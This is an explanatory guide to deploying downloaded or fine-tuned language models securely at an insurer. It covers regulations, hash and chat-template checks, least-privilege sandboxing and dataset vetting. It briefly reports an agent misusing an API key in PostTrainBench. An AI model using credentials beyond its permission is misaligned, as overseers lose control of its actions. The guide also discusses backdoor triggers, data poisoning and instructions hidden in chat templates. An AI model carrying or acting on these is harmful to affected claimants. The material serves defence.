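Governments have mostly published advice. In the United States, no general federal statute sets out how a private company must check a model it has downloaded. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries issued in April 2024, advises organisations to inspect an outside model in a separate, secure environment and confirm its origin and integrity with signatures or checksums before running it in their normal environment. Insurers face closer supervision, because many state regulators have adopted a 2023 template bulletin under which they expect insurers to check AI systems from third parties.

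The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is voluntary. Under it, organisations that use a poorly documented model should record why they chose it, assess the risk and add controls. AI systems should also have only the permissions they need on other systems. Data protection law is binding and requires appropriate security whenever a model handles personal data.

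The European Union has the most detailed law. Under its AI Act, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model can take on some of the duties of a model developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, or a third of 10²³ operations if the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure and the original isn't among the most powerful models. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight per token. If the insurer trains Qwen3.8-27B once on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

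6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is about 40,000 times below that fallback threshold. Almost no ordinary fine-tuner would reach it.

An organisation's duties under the EU's AI Act depend largely on what it uses the model for. The Act lists high-risk uses, including risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Organisations that deploy systems for these uses must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, monitor how they work and keep logs for at least six months. The supplier must address attacks such as data and model poisoning, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so a deployer needs to check which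 date now applies. A model that drafts replies to car insurance claims probably falls outside the list, but the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance still require insurers to manage the risks of their computer systems and suppliers.

None of these texts requires proof that a model has no backdoor, which no deployer could supply.

### A developer's official release

Suppose the insurer downloads Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba's own repository to draft replies to claims. It should check the exact spelling of the publisher's name, verify the hashes or signature, and keep using that copy so that later changes to the repository don't affect it. It should choose a file format that stores only numbers and not run Python files from the repository. It should also read the chat template, since anyone who does so can identify added instructions, according to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large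 scale validation*. If the insurer wants a compressed version, it can make one itself instead of trusting a repackager.

The software that loads the model also needs updating. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in a widely used library for image models that let a specially prepared repository run code without the user's permission. Hugging Face released a corrected version in May 2026. One of the flaws worked even when the model was stored on the user's computer, so keeping a local copy does not remove the need for updates. The researchers who found these flaws also found a similar one in the company's library for language models.

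A drafting model needs the text of the claim and somewhere to save its letter. The insurer can withhold everything else, such as shell access, passwords and all network access, including DNS. A clerk should read each draft before it goes out.

The remaining risk is whatever Alibaba trained into the model, deliberately or by accident. Clerks will catch obvious errors but may not notice that one garage's customers are wrongly rejected more often than others. If clerks record every wrong rejection, the insurer can count them by garage, region and type of claim. At the error rates in the earlier example, ten claims from the affected garage would produce about 9.6 wrong rejections, compared with 0.2 from a typical garage. The insurer could find this pattern without knowing the trigger in advance, but only if the trigger matches something it records.

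### A stranger's fine-tune or adapter

The insurer should first ask whether it needs the stranger's version. Having an agent fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model would cost more than the $30 job in PostTrainBench, but often much less than investigating a suspect model. The stranger's version is worth considering mainly if it depends on data or skill the insurer can't get elsewhere.

If so, the insurer should run all the checks it would run on an official release and compare the chat template with the original developer's. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can look for hidden programs and suspicious instructions in a GGUF file without running the model, though it doesn't check how the weights make the model behave. Staff should keep an adapter separate from the base model so that they can run the same prompts with and without it. They should also test the model in an isolated copy of the real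 set-up, with the same tools, fake credentials and a log of every command and domain name lookup.

In use, this model should have no shell, no open network access, no real credentials and no store of past customers' data. If it needs a tool, the insurer can provide a narrow one, such as a program that looks up one claim by number and can't change anything. A person should approve any action with consequences.

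These limits protect against theft much better than against bad judgement. A topic could still act as a trigger and change what the model writes, and neither the scanner nor a few thousand test prompts would rule that out. The insurer might reasonably accept this risk for drafting routine letters, but it should reject the model for deciding payments without review or writing security-critical code.

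### An agent that fine-tunes on public data

Here the insurer has to restrict both the agent that does the training and the model it delivers. It should specify the official starting checkpoint by its hash and have staff approve a list of datasets after looking up who published each one. The agent can then choose from saved copies of those datasets in an internal store. Staff should read samples from the final mixture, including any examples the agent wrote, and test the result against the unmodified model. The insurer should keep the log of the run where the agent can't edit it.

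While training the model, the agent needs computing time and access to that store. It doesn't need the open web, company passwords or permission to deploy its own model. Restricting the agent's permissions is more reliable than giving it instructions, as the misuse of the API key in PostTrainBench showed. If training requires real claims letters, the insurer can add them in a later stage, on a machine with no internet connection.

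The delivered model should have the same restrictions as a model downloaded from a stranger until a named person has reviewed the tests and the log. Some restrictions may then be worth relaxing, because the insurer knows where the model came from and which examples it was trained on. The insurer still can't rule out poison that can't be seen in any single row or that arises only when two datasets are combined. If the model misbehaves later, the insurer can find the dataset responsible and train again without it, which it couldn't do with a stranger's model.
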